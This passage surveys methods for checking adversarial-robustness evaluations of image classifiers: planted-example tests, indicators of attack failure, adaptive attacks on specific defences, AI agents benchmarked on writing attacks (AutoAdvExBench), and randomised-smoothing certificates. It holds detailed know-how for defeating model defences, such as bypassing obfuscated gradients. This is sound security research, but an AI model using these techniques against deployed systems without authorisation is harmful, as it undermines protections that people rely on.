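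AutoAttack now prints a warning whenever Square Attack lowers robust accuracy by more than 0.2 percentage points beyond the gradient-based attacks. On a test set of 10,000 images, that is 20 images. RobustBench flags such entries as potentially unreliable and encourages others to try adaptive attacks on them. When Croce and colleagues described the flag, Xiao's network was the only entry that had it.

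The flag works only if Square Attack succeeds. If a defence defeats both Square Attack and the gradient-based attacks, as the anti-adversary layer did, AutoAttack may print no warning.

### Planting an adversarial example

Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, test the attack by modifying the defended network so that an adversarial example certainly exists for each image, then checking whether the attack finds it. If the attack misses these examples, its failure on the original network is not evidence that the network is robust.

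The test keeps every layer except the last, so the attack still has to work through whatever made the original defence difficult. Call the output of these layers the features, *f\**(*x*). For each test image, the evaluator does the following:

1. Draw 999 random points from inside the attacker's budget, and add the original image to make 1,000 inner points.
2. Draw one more point at a corner of the budget, where every colour value has changed by the full ε. This is the planted example.
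3. Train a new last layer, with weights *w* and bias *b*, that separates the planted example from all the inner points:

$$w^\top f^*(x)+b<0\ \text{ for every inner point},\qquad w^\top f^*(x_{\text{planted}})+b>0$$

4. Run the original attack on this two-class network, starting from the original image, and record whether it changes the label.

If no layer separates the points perfectly, the evaluator skips the image. Zimmermann and colleagues also rescale the weights so that the new scores cover roughly the same range as the old ones, because very large or small scores can themselves make an attack fail. The attack's test score is the share of images on which it succeeds, and they set the pass mark at 0.95.

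To make the test hard enough to expose a weak attack, Zimmermann and colleagues place the dividing line very close to the planted example, so that few other points count as adversarial. They also measure how often a random search succeeds, using 200 points from inside the budget and 200 from its corners. If random search does nearly as well as the attack, the attack's score means little. A test can also be too hard, so they recommend starting with the hardest version and relaxing it until the attack succeeds almost every time. If the attack doesn't reach that rate on any version, it fails the test.

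Zimmermann and colleagues applied the test to the published evaluations of 13 defences, using 512 CIFAR-10 images, and 11 evaluations failed. Other researchers had already broken 11 of the defences, and they broke the remaining two. One of those two was a training method by Sarkar and colleagues, whose evaluation scored 0.04 on the test. The code had left the batch-normalisation layers unfrozen, so the network's behaviour changed during the attack. After Zimmermann and colleagues froze the layers and increased the PGD steps from 20 to 75, the test score rose to 1.0 and the defence's robust accuracy fell from 60.15% to 1% or less.

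Two flawed evaluations passed the test. In one, the attack tried to move the network away from its predicted label rather than the correct label, so it corrected some of the network's own mistakes. The test could not detect this because the modified network always labels the original image correctly. In the other, random search alone succeeded more than 75% of the time, so the test was too easy.

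Four of the 13 stronger attacks also failed the test, scoring below 0.95, although the abstract says that stronger attacks pass. All four had greatly reduced the defence's robust accuracy. A low score therefore means that an attack is probably missing adversarial examples, but the attack may still find enough to break a particular defence.

### Using the test on dynamic defences

An evaluator can treat the purifier and all but the last layer of the classifier as a feature extractor, and replace only the last layer. If the purifier is random, a new layer that separates the points on one run may fail on the next, especially because the decision boundary is so close to the planted example. The evaluator could train the layer on several runs and keep only the planted examples that it misclassifies on, say, 95% of validation runs.

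A good purifier may also remove the difference between the planted example and the inner points, in which case the test would skip the image. If it skipped most images, the score would describe only those on which purification works badly. The test also requires a lot of computation, since passing 1,001 points once through a purifier with 100 denoising steps takes about 100,000 steps per image before the attack begins.

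There is little evidence on how well the test works for stochastic defences. One of the 13 defences, mixup inference, blends each input with other images chosen at random. Its original evaluation failed the test, and so did the stronger attack that broke it. The designers of the stronger attack thought their attack could be improved, which fits its low score. But the test may also be too hard when the features keep changing.

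None of the 13 defences solves an optimisation problem for each input. The test should transfer fairly easily to an inner-optimisation defence that uses a separate network to purify the image. It is less suitable for Hedge Defense, DENT or the anti-adversary layer, which use the classifier's own predictions to decide what to change. The test gives the classifier a new last layer and only two classes, so these defences would make different changes, and the attack would face a different defence from the one under evaluation. Zimmermann and colleagues expect developers of unusual defences to design their own versions of the test.

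### Indicators of attack failure

An evaluator can also examine the attack's search for adversarial examples. In *Indicators of Attack Failure*, Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2021) propose six automatic checks and a remedy for the problem each one detects.

| Indicator | When it triggers | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Unavailable gradients | The gradient is zero, or computing it causes an error | Use BPDA |
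| Unstable predictions | The loss varies by at least 10% very close to the image | Use EOT |
| Silent success | The search found an adversarial image but returned another that does not work | Keep the best image |
| Incomplete optimisation | The last ten steps account for at least 1% of the total improvement in the loss | Take more or larger steps |
| Transfer failure | The image fools a substitute model but not the defence | Include the whole defence in the attack |
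| Unconstrained attack failure | The attack fails even with no limit on the perturbation | Change the loss |

To measure instability, the evaluator computes the loss $L_0$ at the image and the losses $L_1,\dots,L_{100}$ at random points very close to it, then averages the relative differences:

$$V=\min\Big(\frac1{100}\sum_{i=1}^{100}\Big|\frac{L_0-L_i}{L_0}\Big|,\;1\Big)$$

For a stochastic defence, *V* also includes the variation between runs, so the indicator can detect randomness as well as a jagged loss. The check for incomplete optimisation uses $\hat L^{(t)}$, the best loss found by step *t* of an attack with *n* steps:

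$$D=\frac{\big|\hat L^{(n)}-\hat L^{(n-10)}\big|}{\max_t\hat L^{(t)}-\min_t\hat L^{(t)}}$$

Using the best loss so far prevents random jumps near the end from hiding whether the search is still making progress.

The evaluator checks the first two indicators on a few images before running the full attack, and the next three afterwards. If the attack still fails without an obvious cause, the evaluator runs it with no limit on the perturbation size. Pintor and colleagues found that silent success was a common programming error. The versions of PGD in the four most widely used Python attack libraries returned the last image they reached, even if an earlier one had fooled the model.

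They tested the method on defences that other researchers had already broken, using 100 images for each. The original evaluation of Guo and colleagues' defence, which transforms each image at random, gave 32% robust accuracy but triggered the indicators for unstable predictions, silent success and incomplete optimisation. APGD lowered the accuracy to 12%, and an attack with the remedies for all three lowered it to 0%. For a defence based on JPEG compression, the original transfer attack left accuracy at 74% and triggered the indicator for transfer failure. Adding BPDA and a loss that favours confident mistakes lowered accuracy to about 1%.

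The indicators are less informative about inner-optimisation defences. Pintor and colleagues did not test them on any such defence, and no indicator checks whether the gradient is correct. The indicator for unavailable gradients would not flag the inaccurate gradients that the adjoint method produces for DiffPure. An evaluator needs to compare the gradients separately with those from ordinary backpropagation, as Lee and Kim did on a shortened DiffPure.

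The unconstrained attack can also raise doubts about evaluations that seem sound. Pintor and colleagues ran APGD without a limit on perturbation size on six recent robust models, most of them from RobustBench. For every model, it failed on at least two of the ten images they tried, and they concluded that all six evaluations were unreliable. That conclusion seems too strong for the adversarially trained models, because later attacks have lowered the scores of the leading RobustBench models very little at the usual limit of 8/255. The failures show that APGD can get stuck when it starts far from a useful region. They give an evaluator good reason to try another loss, but do not show how far the original score would fall.

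### "Ensemble everything everywhere"

Two of these checks exposed a weak evaluation of a defence that attracted attention in 2024. Fort and Lakshminarayanan's "Ensemble everything everywhere" makes several copies of each image at different resolutions, adds random noise and other random changes, and classifies them together. It also combines predictions from several layers of the network using a rule called CrossMax, which rescales the scores and then uses the third-highest score across the layers for each class.

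The defence seemed promising partly because of its gradients. Optimising a blank image towards a class such as "cat", with no limit on the change, produced recognisable cat-like features, as it often does with adversarially robust networks. This suggested that gradient attacks could work through the defence. Its scores under AutoAttack were also plausible.

In *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) plotted the loss around an image and found many sharp spikes. Holding the randomness fixed made the surface much smoother, and averaging over many runs removed most of the spikes, so randomness was a major cause of them. They then applied Zimmermann and colleagues' test, and the original attack found only 60% of the planted adversarial examples. The exact percentage is hard to interpret because they leave out many details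 of how they adapted the test to a random defence, but the result is consistent with the plots.

They built a stronger attack by adding existing methods one at a time. The table shows robust accuracy on 100 images with a perturbation budget of 8/255, averaged over ten runs.

| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| PGD with 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
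| Replace CrossMax with a simple average during the attack | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| Add EOT | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| Add more steps and draws, and change the loss | 11.3% | 13.8% |
| Combine with a separate APGD attack | 10.9% | 13.6% |

The largest single drop in accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 came from replacing CrossMax, the defence's aggregation rule, when computing the attack's gradients. The resulting images still had to fool the full defence, including CrossMax, so the rule had mainly been obstructing the gradient.

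Zhang and colleagues report that AutoAttack succeeds on at most 52% of CIFAR-100 images and the adaptive attack on over 85%. Both figures include the roughly 36% of images that the defence misclassifies without an attack. AutoAttack made the defence misclassify about a quarter of the 64.1% of images it otherwise gets right, and the adaptive attack almost four-fifths. The recognisable perturbations had shown only that gradients were useful for large changes to the image.

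#### Errors that make an attack look too strong

The first version of Zhang and colleagues' report overstated the attack's success because of a bug. The attack ran in several stages, and the 8/255 limit was applied at each stage relative to the previous stage's output instead of the original image. After *k* stages, a colour value could have changed by up to *k* × 8/255, and the perturbations reached ten times the allowed size. Fort found the mistake, and Zhang and colleagues published a corrected version.

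Accuracy under attack is an upper bound on robust accuracy only if every perturbation stays within the budget. Zhang and colleagues recommend saving the finished adversarial images and checking them with a separate program that uses the original defence and data. Such a program can measure the largest change to each image directly and, for a stochastic defence, score the images on validation draws.

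### Compression that remained hard to attack

In the compression defences that *Keep It Real* examines, a neural network compresses and reconstructs each image before classification. The study asks why some of these defences resist attack better than others. Its explanation is realism, meaning how closely the reconstructed images as a group resemble natural ones. The networks learn by minimising

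$$L=L_{\text{rate}}+\lambda\,\mathcal D-\beta\,\mathcal R$$

where $L_{\text{rate}}$ is the size of the compressed file, $\mathcal D$ is the difference between the original and the reconstruction, and $\mathcal R$ is realism. A high value of β encourages the network to invent plausible detail, such as the texture of leaves, in place of what compression removed. The researchers suggest that this new detail hides the perturbation and keeps the image similar to those the classifier learnt from.

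The attacks were direct PGD through the compressor, BPDA with two kinds of stand-in, and an attack that made the reconstruction as inaccurate as possible. For networks with adjustable realism, another attack used gradients computed at one realism setting against the network at a different setting.

The compressor Hyperprior failed two of the basic checks. On ImageNet at 4/255, white-box PGD left accuracy at 78.84%, about the same as with no attack, while an attack that ignored the compressor reduced it to 48.76%. White-box PGD with 400 steps and a budget of 16/255 still left accuracy at 77.84%. Replacing the gradient with random numbers gave almost the same result, so the real gradient did not help the attacker. BPDA with a trained imitation of the compressor lowered accuracy at 4/255 to 0.98%.

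CRDR, which has adjustable realism, was much harder to break. Direct PGD was the best attack or close to it in most tests, and accuracy fell steadily as the budget grew. But most of the study's comparisons use only ten PGD steps. The researchers ran longer attacks on 5,000 images, and these reduced accuracy considerably:

| PGD steps | Low realism, 4/255 | High realism, 4/255 | Low realism, 8/255 | High realism, 8/255 |
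|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 16.24% | 36.10% | 8.56% | 24.36% |
| 50 | 9.38% | 23.30% | 3.12% | 10.86% |
| 100 | 8.24% | 20.84% | 2.42% | 8.86% |
| 400 | 7.68% | 19.22% | 1.52% | 6.46% |

The advantage of high realism remained after 400 steps, but the defence no longer looked strong. The study compares CRDR's 35.88% accuracy after ten steps at 4/255 with 33.20% for an adversarially trained network. After 400 steps, CRDR's accuracy fell to 19.22%. Combining CRDR with 11 robust RobustBench models also lowered the accuracy of all 11 under attack, by about four to six points at 4/255.

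It is unclear how much of the remaining difficulty is real robustness. The researchers argue that realism does not work by spoiling gradients, because the loss surface was about equally uneven at low and high realism. However, both surfaces varied about six times as much as the unprotected classifier's. The researchers concede in an appendix that CRDR spoils gradients to some extent. When the defence compressed an image repeatedly, attacks that computed gradients through fewer rounds of compression worked better than attacks that computed them through every round.

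A failed attack can make a defence look much more robust than it is. With 50 rounds of JPEG compression as the defence, accuracy was 67.92% when the attack computed gradients through all 50 rounds and 7.10% when it computed them through only one.

In another failed test, the researchers used BPDA with a trained imitation of Lee and Kim's diffusion purifier. Accuracy was 69% under attack and 68% without the attack. They rightly blamed the attack, concluding that the imitation had not captured how much the purifier's output varies. A slower attack through a purifier with nine denoising steps worked, but it took two days on two powerful graphics processors for 64 images. The researchers therefore present high realism as an obstacle that future attacks should try to overcome, and would call the defence robust only if such attacks kept failing.

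### When an attack passes every check

Pintor and colleagues compare their method to software testing, which can find known kinds of error but cannot show that a program has none. Their indicators examine the path the search took, so they give no information about adversarial examples in parts of the perturbation budget that the search never reached. Finding a planted example shows that the attack can reach at least one target through the defence. But the original classifier's adversarial examples may be harder to reach than the planted one, and Zimmermann and colleagues describe passing their test as necessary but not sufficient for a sound evaluation.

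Their results give a rough estimate of how much confidence a pass should add. Nine of the 13 stronger attacks passed, compared with two of the 13 flawed evaluations, so a pass was 4.5 times as common among the stronger attacks. If an evaluator gave an attack an even chance of being sound, a pass would raise that to 82%. If only one evaluation in ten were sound, which is plausible given the history of these defences, a pass would raise the chance to 33%. The sample is small and includes only defences that someone had broken, so the ratio could be quite different for a new diffusion purifier.

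## Choosing who or what designs the attack

When a missed planted example or another warning sign shows that an attack is faulty, the evaluator needs a better one. The evaluator can run a fixed suite of attacks, have a program search combinations of known techniques, ask an AI agent to write an attack, or rely on outside experts.

| Source of the attack | Reliability on dynamic defences | Cost | Comparability |
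|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed suite | Often overstates robustness | Computing time only | Every defence faces the same attacks |
| Automated search | Better, if the right techniques are in the search space | More computing time | Same search, but a different attack for each defence |
| AI agents | Broke about a third of real defences in 2025 | A few dollars per defence, plus computing time | Depends on the agent |
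| Outside experts | Best record so far | Skilled work that few people volunteer | Depends on which defences experts choose to attack |

### A fixed suite

Croce and Hein introduced AutoAttack in *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020) and tested it on more than 50 models from 35 defences. They treated deterministic and stochastic defences separately, and AutoAttack has a version for each. Sitawarin and colleagues explain that the stochastic version runs only the two APGD attacks and averages each gradient over 20 draws. It leaves out FAB and Square Attack.

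Liu and colleagues report that DiffPure's developers found cases in which this version was weaker than the standard one, although it should be stronger against a random purifier. Liu and colleagues also found it weaker than a short PGD attack, which they say is because it scores each image on a single run. The table gives robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, including results for their repaired version, which uses 20 runs.

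| Purifier | AutoAttack for random models | The same, repaired | PGD, 20 steps with ten draws each |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiffPure | 62.11% | 56.25% | 55.96% |
| DiffPure with a smaller diffusion network | 57.81% | 46.88% | 48.63% |
| DiffPure with DDIM | 50.20% | 40.62% | 44.73% |

The repair lowered the scores by 6 to 11 points, but the repaired attack took nearly 25 hours on the smaller purifier, five times as long as PGD. The repaired attack's scores for the first two purifiers are still too high, since longer PGD attacks produced lower ones.

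The selection error may not explain why the standard version sometimes did better, since both versions seem to share the faulty code. The standard version runs four attacks instead of two, so it has more chances to find an adversarial image, or to record one that fooled the defence only by chance.

Adding EOT to the standard version of AutoAttack does not make it reliable either. Sitawarin and colleagues tried this with ten draws against their random transformations, and it did much worse than the usual EOT attack on both Imagenette and CIFAR-10. In Lee and Kim's tests, the gap between AutoAttack and PGD widened as the purifier added more noise.

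Researchers still use AutoAttack on purifiers because it makes results easy to compare. *AMRM-Pure* (2026), which proposes a new purifier, cites several studies in which AutoAttack overestimated the robustness of diffusion models. It uses AutoAttack anyway, with gradients computed through the whole purifier, to allow a fair comparison with adversarial training. But running the same attack on both defences tends to favour the purifier.

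RobustBench could switch from AutoAttack to another attack. Croce and colleagues promised to do so if the new attack needed no tuning, took similar computation, and consistently did better on a wide range of models. *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (Liu, Peng and Tang, 2022) offers one candidate. Its program builds a suite by repeatedly adding the attack that brings the largest improvement per extra step. Liu, Peng and Tang ran the finished suites, without further tuning, on 45 leading RobustBench defences and improved on the best known evaluation for 29 of them. AutoAttack was still the standard tool in September 2026, according to *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification*. The 45 defences had met RobustBench's restrictions, so the result is little evidence about dynamic defences.

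### Automated search over known techniques

A program can also build a different attack for each defence. Yao, Bielik and colleagues (2021), in *Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks on Adversarial Defenses*, observed that experts who break defences keep reusing the same techniques. They organised these into a search space with three parts:

- **Attack algorithm.** The program chooses among eight algorithms, including PGD, APGD, FAB and Square Attack. It also sets the number of steps, the random starting points and the number of EOT draws.
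- **Changes to the network.** The program can remove any layer whose output has the same size as its input. It can also apply BPDA, using either the identity or one of two small trained networks as the stand-in.
- **Loss.** The program chooses the formula for the loss, whether to aim at a particular wrong label, and whether to use the raw class scores or the probabilities.

The changed network serves only to produce adversarial images. An image counts as a success only if it also fools the original defence.

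Yao and colleagues' tool, A³, first runs APGD on altered versions of the network to find the most useful alteration. It then tries 64 attacks on 100 images, keeps the best quarter of the attacks, doubles the number of images, and repeats until one attack remains. The tool normally runs this search three times, each time on the images that the earlier attacks failed to break.

The comparison of A³ with AutoAttack covered 24 defences, using AutoAttack's random version where appropriate and adding BPDA where a defence had no usable gradient. For ten defences, A³ found adversarial examples for an additional 3.0% to 50.8% of the images. For the other 14, it was about as strong as AutoAttack and typically twice as fast. On five adversarially trained models from RobustBench, the two tools' results differed by at most 0.1 points.

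Four of the tests are especially relevant to dynamic defences because they add preprocessing to networks that Yao and colleagues also attacked without it. One of the two defences combines JPEG compression with a "reverse sigmoid" layer that obfuscates the gradient, and the other rotates the image at random.

| Network | Added defence | Network alone, under A³ | With the defence, under AutoAttack | With the defence, under A³ |
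|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarially trained | JPEG and reverse sigmoid | 60.01% | 60.72% | 60.04% |
| Adversarially trained | Random rotation | 60.01% | 49.53% | 41.99% |
| Little robustness | JPEG and reverse sigmoid | 5.16% | 15.27% | 5.24% |
| Little robustness | Random rotation | 5.16% | 22.29% | 13.45% |

Under AutoAttack, JPEG compression and the reverse sigmoid seemed to add ten points to the weaker network. Under A³ the gain was less than 0.1 points, mainly because the tool removed the reverse sigmoid while computing the attack. The figures for rotation are less certain. They may be too high, because PGD defeated random rotation completely in Gao and colleagues' ImageNet test, or too low, because A³ keeps the first image that fools the defence, even if it did so by chance.

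The result of a search can depend heavily on the time allowed. An adversarially trained version of Xiao and colleagues' network had a robust accuracy at 4/255 of 64.91% under AutoAttack and 63.56% under A³ with the usual limit of three seconds per image for each attack. When Yao and colleagues raised the limit to 30 seconds, robust accuracy fell to 17.70%. The search then took 26 hours on one graphics processor, and running the attack it found took another 38 hours.

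A³ came close to matching attacks designed by hand. One defence, which also rejects suspicious inputs, kept 31.6% robust accuracy against its developers' best attack. A³ reduced it to 39.54% using three attacks and 26.87% using eight. Experts had reduced two other defences to 0% and 0.16%, while A³ reduced them to 3.07% and 2.31%. For the second of these two, Yao and colleagues had deliberately removed the experts' algorithm from A³.

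The tests of A³ did not include a diffusion purifier, and A³ would probably need checkpointing to attack one well. Computing time is also a problem, because the attack by Du, Hill and Cai with exact gradients took 18 minutes per image. Trying 64 attacks of that length on 100 images, which is only the start of the first search, would take 80 days on one processor. An evaluator could instead search on a purifier with five denoising steps and test the best attacks on the full purifier.

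### AI agents that write attacks

A search program can only combine the techniques in its library. An AI agent (a language model that can read files and write and run code) could in principle study a new defence and devise an attack for it. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark that measures how well agents do this.

They began with 612,495 preprints and narrowed them down to 211 papers that propose sufficiently different defences and link to code. They could run the code for only 46 of these, as most of the others relied on outdated software or lacked instructions. Some papers had several implementations, which gave 51 real defences. For comparison, they added 24 defences from a Google training course, whose developers had rewritten published defences to make the code as simple as possible.

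The agent can use the defence's code, a working version of its prediction function, the perturbation limit and 1,000 images. It must return altered versions of those images, and the benchmark measures the defence's accuracy on them. Carlini and colleagues count a defence as broken if this accuracy falls below half its clean accuracy. The last two rows of the table are newer results that they added in the conference version of July 2025.

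| Agent | Simplified defences broken | Real defences broken |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 75% | 13% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 54% | 21% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 79% | 30% |
| Best ensemble of agents | 87% | 37% |

The 13% is approximate because the preprint gives the number of broken defences as six in one place and nine in another. Even so, every agent did far worse on the real defences than on the simplified ones. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Opus 4 did almost equally well on the simplified defences, but Opus 4 broke more than twice as many of the real ones.

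Much of the difficulty came from implementing the defences rather than from their robustness. Claude 3.7 Sonnet failed to break 40 of the 51 real defences, and in 20 of those cases it never got the defence's prediction function working in the form an attack requires. No agent broke any of the 16 defences written for an old version of the TensorFlow library, because the agents kept calling functions that did not exist in that version. For some stochastic defences, the agent wrote a correct version but rejected it because its outputs did not exactly match the original's, although such mismatches are normal for a random defence. An evaluator could prevent these failures by providing working code with a standard interface and stating which defences are random.

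Agents also had trouble recognising a useless gradient. In one case, an agent replaced a non-differentiable operation with a made-up gradient unrelated to the defence, so the program ran but the attack failed. Someone who saw only the final score might have concluded that the defence was robust.

The success rates only indirectly measure how well agents could evaluate defences for a leaderboard. An attack that leaves a defence at 40% robust accuracy may count as a success even if the true robust accuracy is zero. No agent can "break" an adversarially trained network with 89.6% clean accuracy and 59.5% robust accuracy if those figures are right. The benchmark includes some adversarially trained networks, so a perfect attacker would probably score below 100%.

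Agents are cheap enough for evaluators to run them several times. In the preprint, the language model cost $0.51 to $3.74 per defence, and going through all 75 defences took 24 to 56 hours on one graphics processor. Attacks on some of the defences had already been published, and a model may have seen them in training, which could inflate the scores. Carlini and colleagues doubt that this mattered much, because giving an agent the relevant attack paper did not significantly improve its success rate.

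The published scores are also old. The newest model in the project's public table of runs, *Traces for Automatic Exploitation of Adversarial Example Defenses*, is Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and the newest in the conference abstract is Opus 4. Current agents would probably do better. *Claudini* (March 2026) reported that agents had designed attacks on language models that outperformed more than 30 existing methods, and argued that such automated research should be the minimum standard for testing a defence. This result is encouraging, but because it concerns language models, it does not show how well agents would attack a diffusion purifier.

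### Outside experts

Human experts have the best record against dynamic defences. According to *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), the best way to attack most image defences has been for a person to write attack code for that specific defence. But a benchmark cannot count on experts to attack every entry. RobustML relied on them to submit attacks and received too few. It ran none of its own, so if nobody attacked a defence, the developers' figure went untested.

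One reason for the shortage may be that researchers get little credit for breaking a single defence. Carlini and colleagues say academics don't usually regard this as a research contribution, so researchers tend to break many defences in one paper. They cite four such papers, which covered eight, nine, ten and thirteen defences. A developer whose defence doesn't fit into a larger study may wait years for an independent attack.

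RobustBench avoids RobustML's main weakness by running AutoAttack on every entry. It also accepts results from outsiders and shows the lowest accuracy from any evaluation in a column headed "best known robust accuracy". For the top three CIFAR-10 entries in 2021, the figures in this column were 0.01 to 0.06 percentage points below the AutoAttack results. All three lower figures came from the developers, who had added one more attack to AutoAttack.

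Outside attacks have made a larger difference to less conventional entries. SODEF's listed accuracy fell by about seven points, though Francesco Croce, one of RobustBench's founders, led the study that lowered it. The column therefore works when someone capable chooses to examine an entry. It also makes the ranked scores harder to compare, because a defence that nobody has examined keeps its AutoAttack score, while one that has been examined may lose several points.

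Experts make mistakes too, such as the oversized perturbations in the first attack on "Ensemble everything everywhere". A benchmark can guard against such mistakes by asking for the finished images, as AutoAdvExBench does, and checking them itself. Checking takes far less computation than the attack and works equally well whether a person, a search program or an agent produced the images.

### Whether known parts can make a standard

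The best evidence on whether a standard attack is possible comes from the 2022 study of nine test-time defences, in which Croce and colleagues listed the most effective attack on each. There were eight different attacks for nine defences, but they had many parts in common:

| Technique | Defences for which it was part of the best attack |
|---|---|
| APGD | 8 of 9 |
| BPDA | 5 of 9 |
| EOT | 3 of 9 |
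| Transfer from another model | 2 of 9 |
| RayS, which needs only the predicted label | 1 of 9 |

One argument for standardisation is that every technique was already known. Even the anti-adversary layer, the defence for which RayS was listed, did worse against APGD images computed on its static model. A suite could run APGD with and without BPDA, EOT and transfer, and keep the best result for each image. This would take several times as much computation as a single attack, but no expert would have to choose the combination. Yao and colleagues' results support this argument, because their program found strong attacks by combining familiar techniques.

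*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* takes the opposite position. It breaks 13 defences and concludes that no single strategy would have worked against all of them, and that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated". The table above also leaves out much of the expert's work. Croce and colleagues had to average gradients over the purification path for one defence, attack a shortened copy of another, and take transfer images from an unrelated network for a third. A suite with the right techniques could still have missed these details.

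Nicholas Carlini and Florian Tramèr co-wrote both that paper and *AutoAdvExBench*, which tests whether agents can automate the same work. The two papers are easier to reconcile if the earlier claim is about fixed procedures, since an agent can read the code and adjust its attack. Scores so far suggest that agents can do this for some defences, but not reliably.

A standard for each family of defences may be more realistic than one for all of them. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) reports that adversarial images computed through one DDIM purifier also fooled other purifiers at a perturbation limit of 4/255. Such images could provide a first test of a new purifier that takes little compute, followed by a reusable attack with exact gradients, such as MEFA. Neither would be much use for testing DENT or Hedge Defense, which contain no generative model. A developer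 could also design a purifier that resists the standard attack without being more robust, so the standard's maintainers would still need attacks that the developer has not seen.

Most of the evidence for known techniques comes from defences that were public when researchers assembled the attacks. A stronger test would fix the suite or search program first, run it on defences published afterwards, and then ask experts to lower the scores. If the experts could rarely lower them by more than a point or two, the case for a standard would be good. AutoAttack would have failed that test in the 2022 study, where the experts' attacks on both SODEF and the contrastive purifier lowered robust accuracy almost nine points further than images transferred from AutoAttack did.

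## Using a proof instead of an attack

An attack gives only an upper bound on robust accuracy, whereas a certificate gives a lower bound. This lower bound is the share of test images on which the prediction is correct and provably cannot change within a given radius. For large networks and stochastic defences, certificates usually come from randomised smoothing. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) proved the guarantee that most later work uses.

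### Why the vote cannot change

Randomised smoothing turns any classifier *f* into a new one, *g*. It adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every colour value, on a scale from 0 to 1, and asks which class *f* returns most often over all possible draws of the noise:

$$g(x)=\arg\max_c \Pr_{\eta}\big[f(x+\eta)=c\big],\qquad \eta\sim\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2 I)$$

An attacker who adds δ to the image shifts the cloud of noisy copies by δ. If the noise is much larger than the shift, the old and new clouds mostly overlap, so the share of copies in each class can't change much.

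Suppose *f* gives the top class to a share $p_A$ of the noisy copies. Cohen and colleagues asked which classifier with that share would suffer most from the shift. The answer is one with a flat boundary at right angles to δ, and the share that remains is

$$\Phi\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\frac{\|\delta\|_2}{\sigma}\Big)$$

Here $\|\delta\|_2$ is the ℓ₂ norm, the square root of the sum of the squared changes, and $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. The top class keeps its majority as long as this share is above one half, which is true for every perturbation smaller than

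$$R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$$

This formula treats all the other classes as a single rival. If the evaluator also knows that the runner-up gets at most a share $p_B$, the radius can be larger:

$$R=\frac{\sigma}{2}\big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\big)$$

If the noise is 0.25 and the top class gets 90% of the copies, the radius is $0.25 \times \Phi^{-1}(0.9) = 0.25 \times 1.28 = 0.32$. Under a perturbation half that size, the top class still gets at least 74% of the copies.

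The proof requires no assumption about *f*, which can be a network of any size and can itself be random. It doesn't use gradients, so a defence can't gain a larger radius by obfuscating them. Cohen and colleagues also proved that the class shares alone can't guarantee a larger radius, because for any perturbation beyond *R* some classifier with the same shares would change its answer.

### The confidence bound

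An evaluator can't run the network on every possible draw of the noise, so they estimate $p_A$ from a sample. Cohen and colleagues first use 100 noisy copies to guess the top class. They then classify 100,000 new copies, calculate a lower confidence bound on the share assigned to that class, and use it in place of $p_A$ in the formula. They set the bound so that the chance of certifying too large a radius is at most 0.1% for each image. If the bound is not above one half, the procedure abstains and the image counts as a failure.

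If 90.3% of 100,000 copies get the same label, the lower bound is about 90.0% and the radius at σ = 0.25 is 0.32. With only 1,000 copies, the same share gives a lower bound of about 87% and a radius of 0.28.

The sample size also limits the radius, even when every copy gets the same label. The lower bound after *n* identical labels is $0.001^{1/n}$, so the largest possible radius is about 3.8σ for 100,000 copies and 3.2σ for 10,000. At σ = 0.25, the limit for 100,000 copies is 0.95. A larger radius requires more noise, which makes the images harder to classify.

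The certificate applies to the ideal vote over all possible noise, but a deployed system votes over a limited number of noisy copies of the input. Cohen and colleagues let the classifier abstain when this vote is too close. With 100 copies, their ImageNet classifier took 0.15 seconds per prediction and abstained on 12% of ordinary photographs, compared with 1% when it used 10,000 copies. They warn that an attacker who stays inside the certified radius can still make the vote nearly even and force the classifier to abstain. This might be acceptable for a service that can treat an abstention as a refusal, but it might not be for a driving system.

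The formula for the remaining share also gives a lower bound on the accuracy of a defence that runs only once per image, since that share is the chance that a single run is right. In the example above, a single run on an image at the edge of the certified radius might be right only half the time.

### How small the certified radius is in the ℓ∞ norm

A radius of 0.32 sounds large beside a limit of 8/255, or 0.031, but the two numbers measure different things. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values. If the attacker changes each of them by ε, the ℓ₂ norm of the perturbation is

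$$\varepsilon\sqrt{3072}\approx55.4\,\varepsilon$$

The certified radius of 0.32 therefore covers every perturbation with an ℓ∞ limit of 0.32/55.4, or about 1.5/255. Covering the usual 8/255 would require a radius of 1.74, which 100,000 noisy copies cannot certify at σ = 0.25. At σ = 0.5, at least 99.97% of the noisy copies would have to get the right label. At σ = 1.0, about 96% would, but even this looks hard to reach because the noise then has a standard deviation as large as the whole range from black to white.

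The gap is wider for larger images. A 224 by 224 ImageNet photograph has 150,528 colour values, so an ℓ₂ radius of 0.5 guarantees an ℓ∞ radius of only 0.33/255, compared with the usual limit of 4/255.

An ℓ₂ certificate covers some changes that the usual ℓ∞ limit excludes. With a radius of 0.32, for example, the attacker may change a single colour value by 81 steps out of 255 if every other value stays the same.

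### A diffusion model as a one-step denoiser

An ordinary classifier does badly on images with this much noise, so Cohen and colleagues trained theirs on noisy images. Salman and colleagues later put a denoiser in front of an existing classifier instead, and treated the two together as *f*. The certificate remains valid because the proof holds for any *f*.

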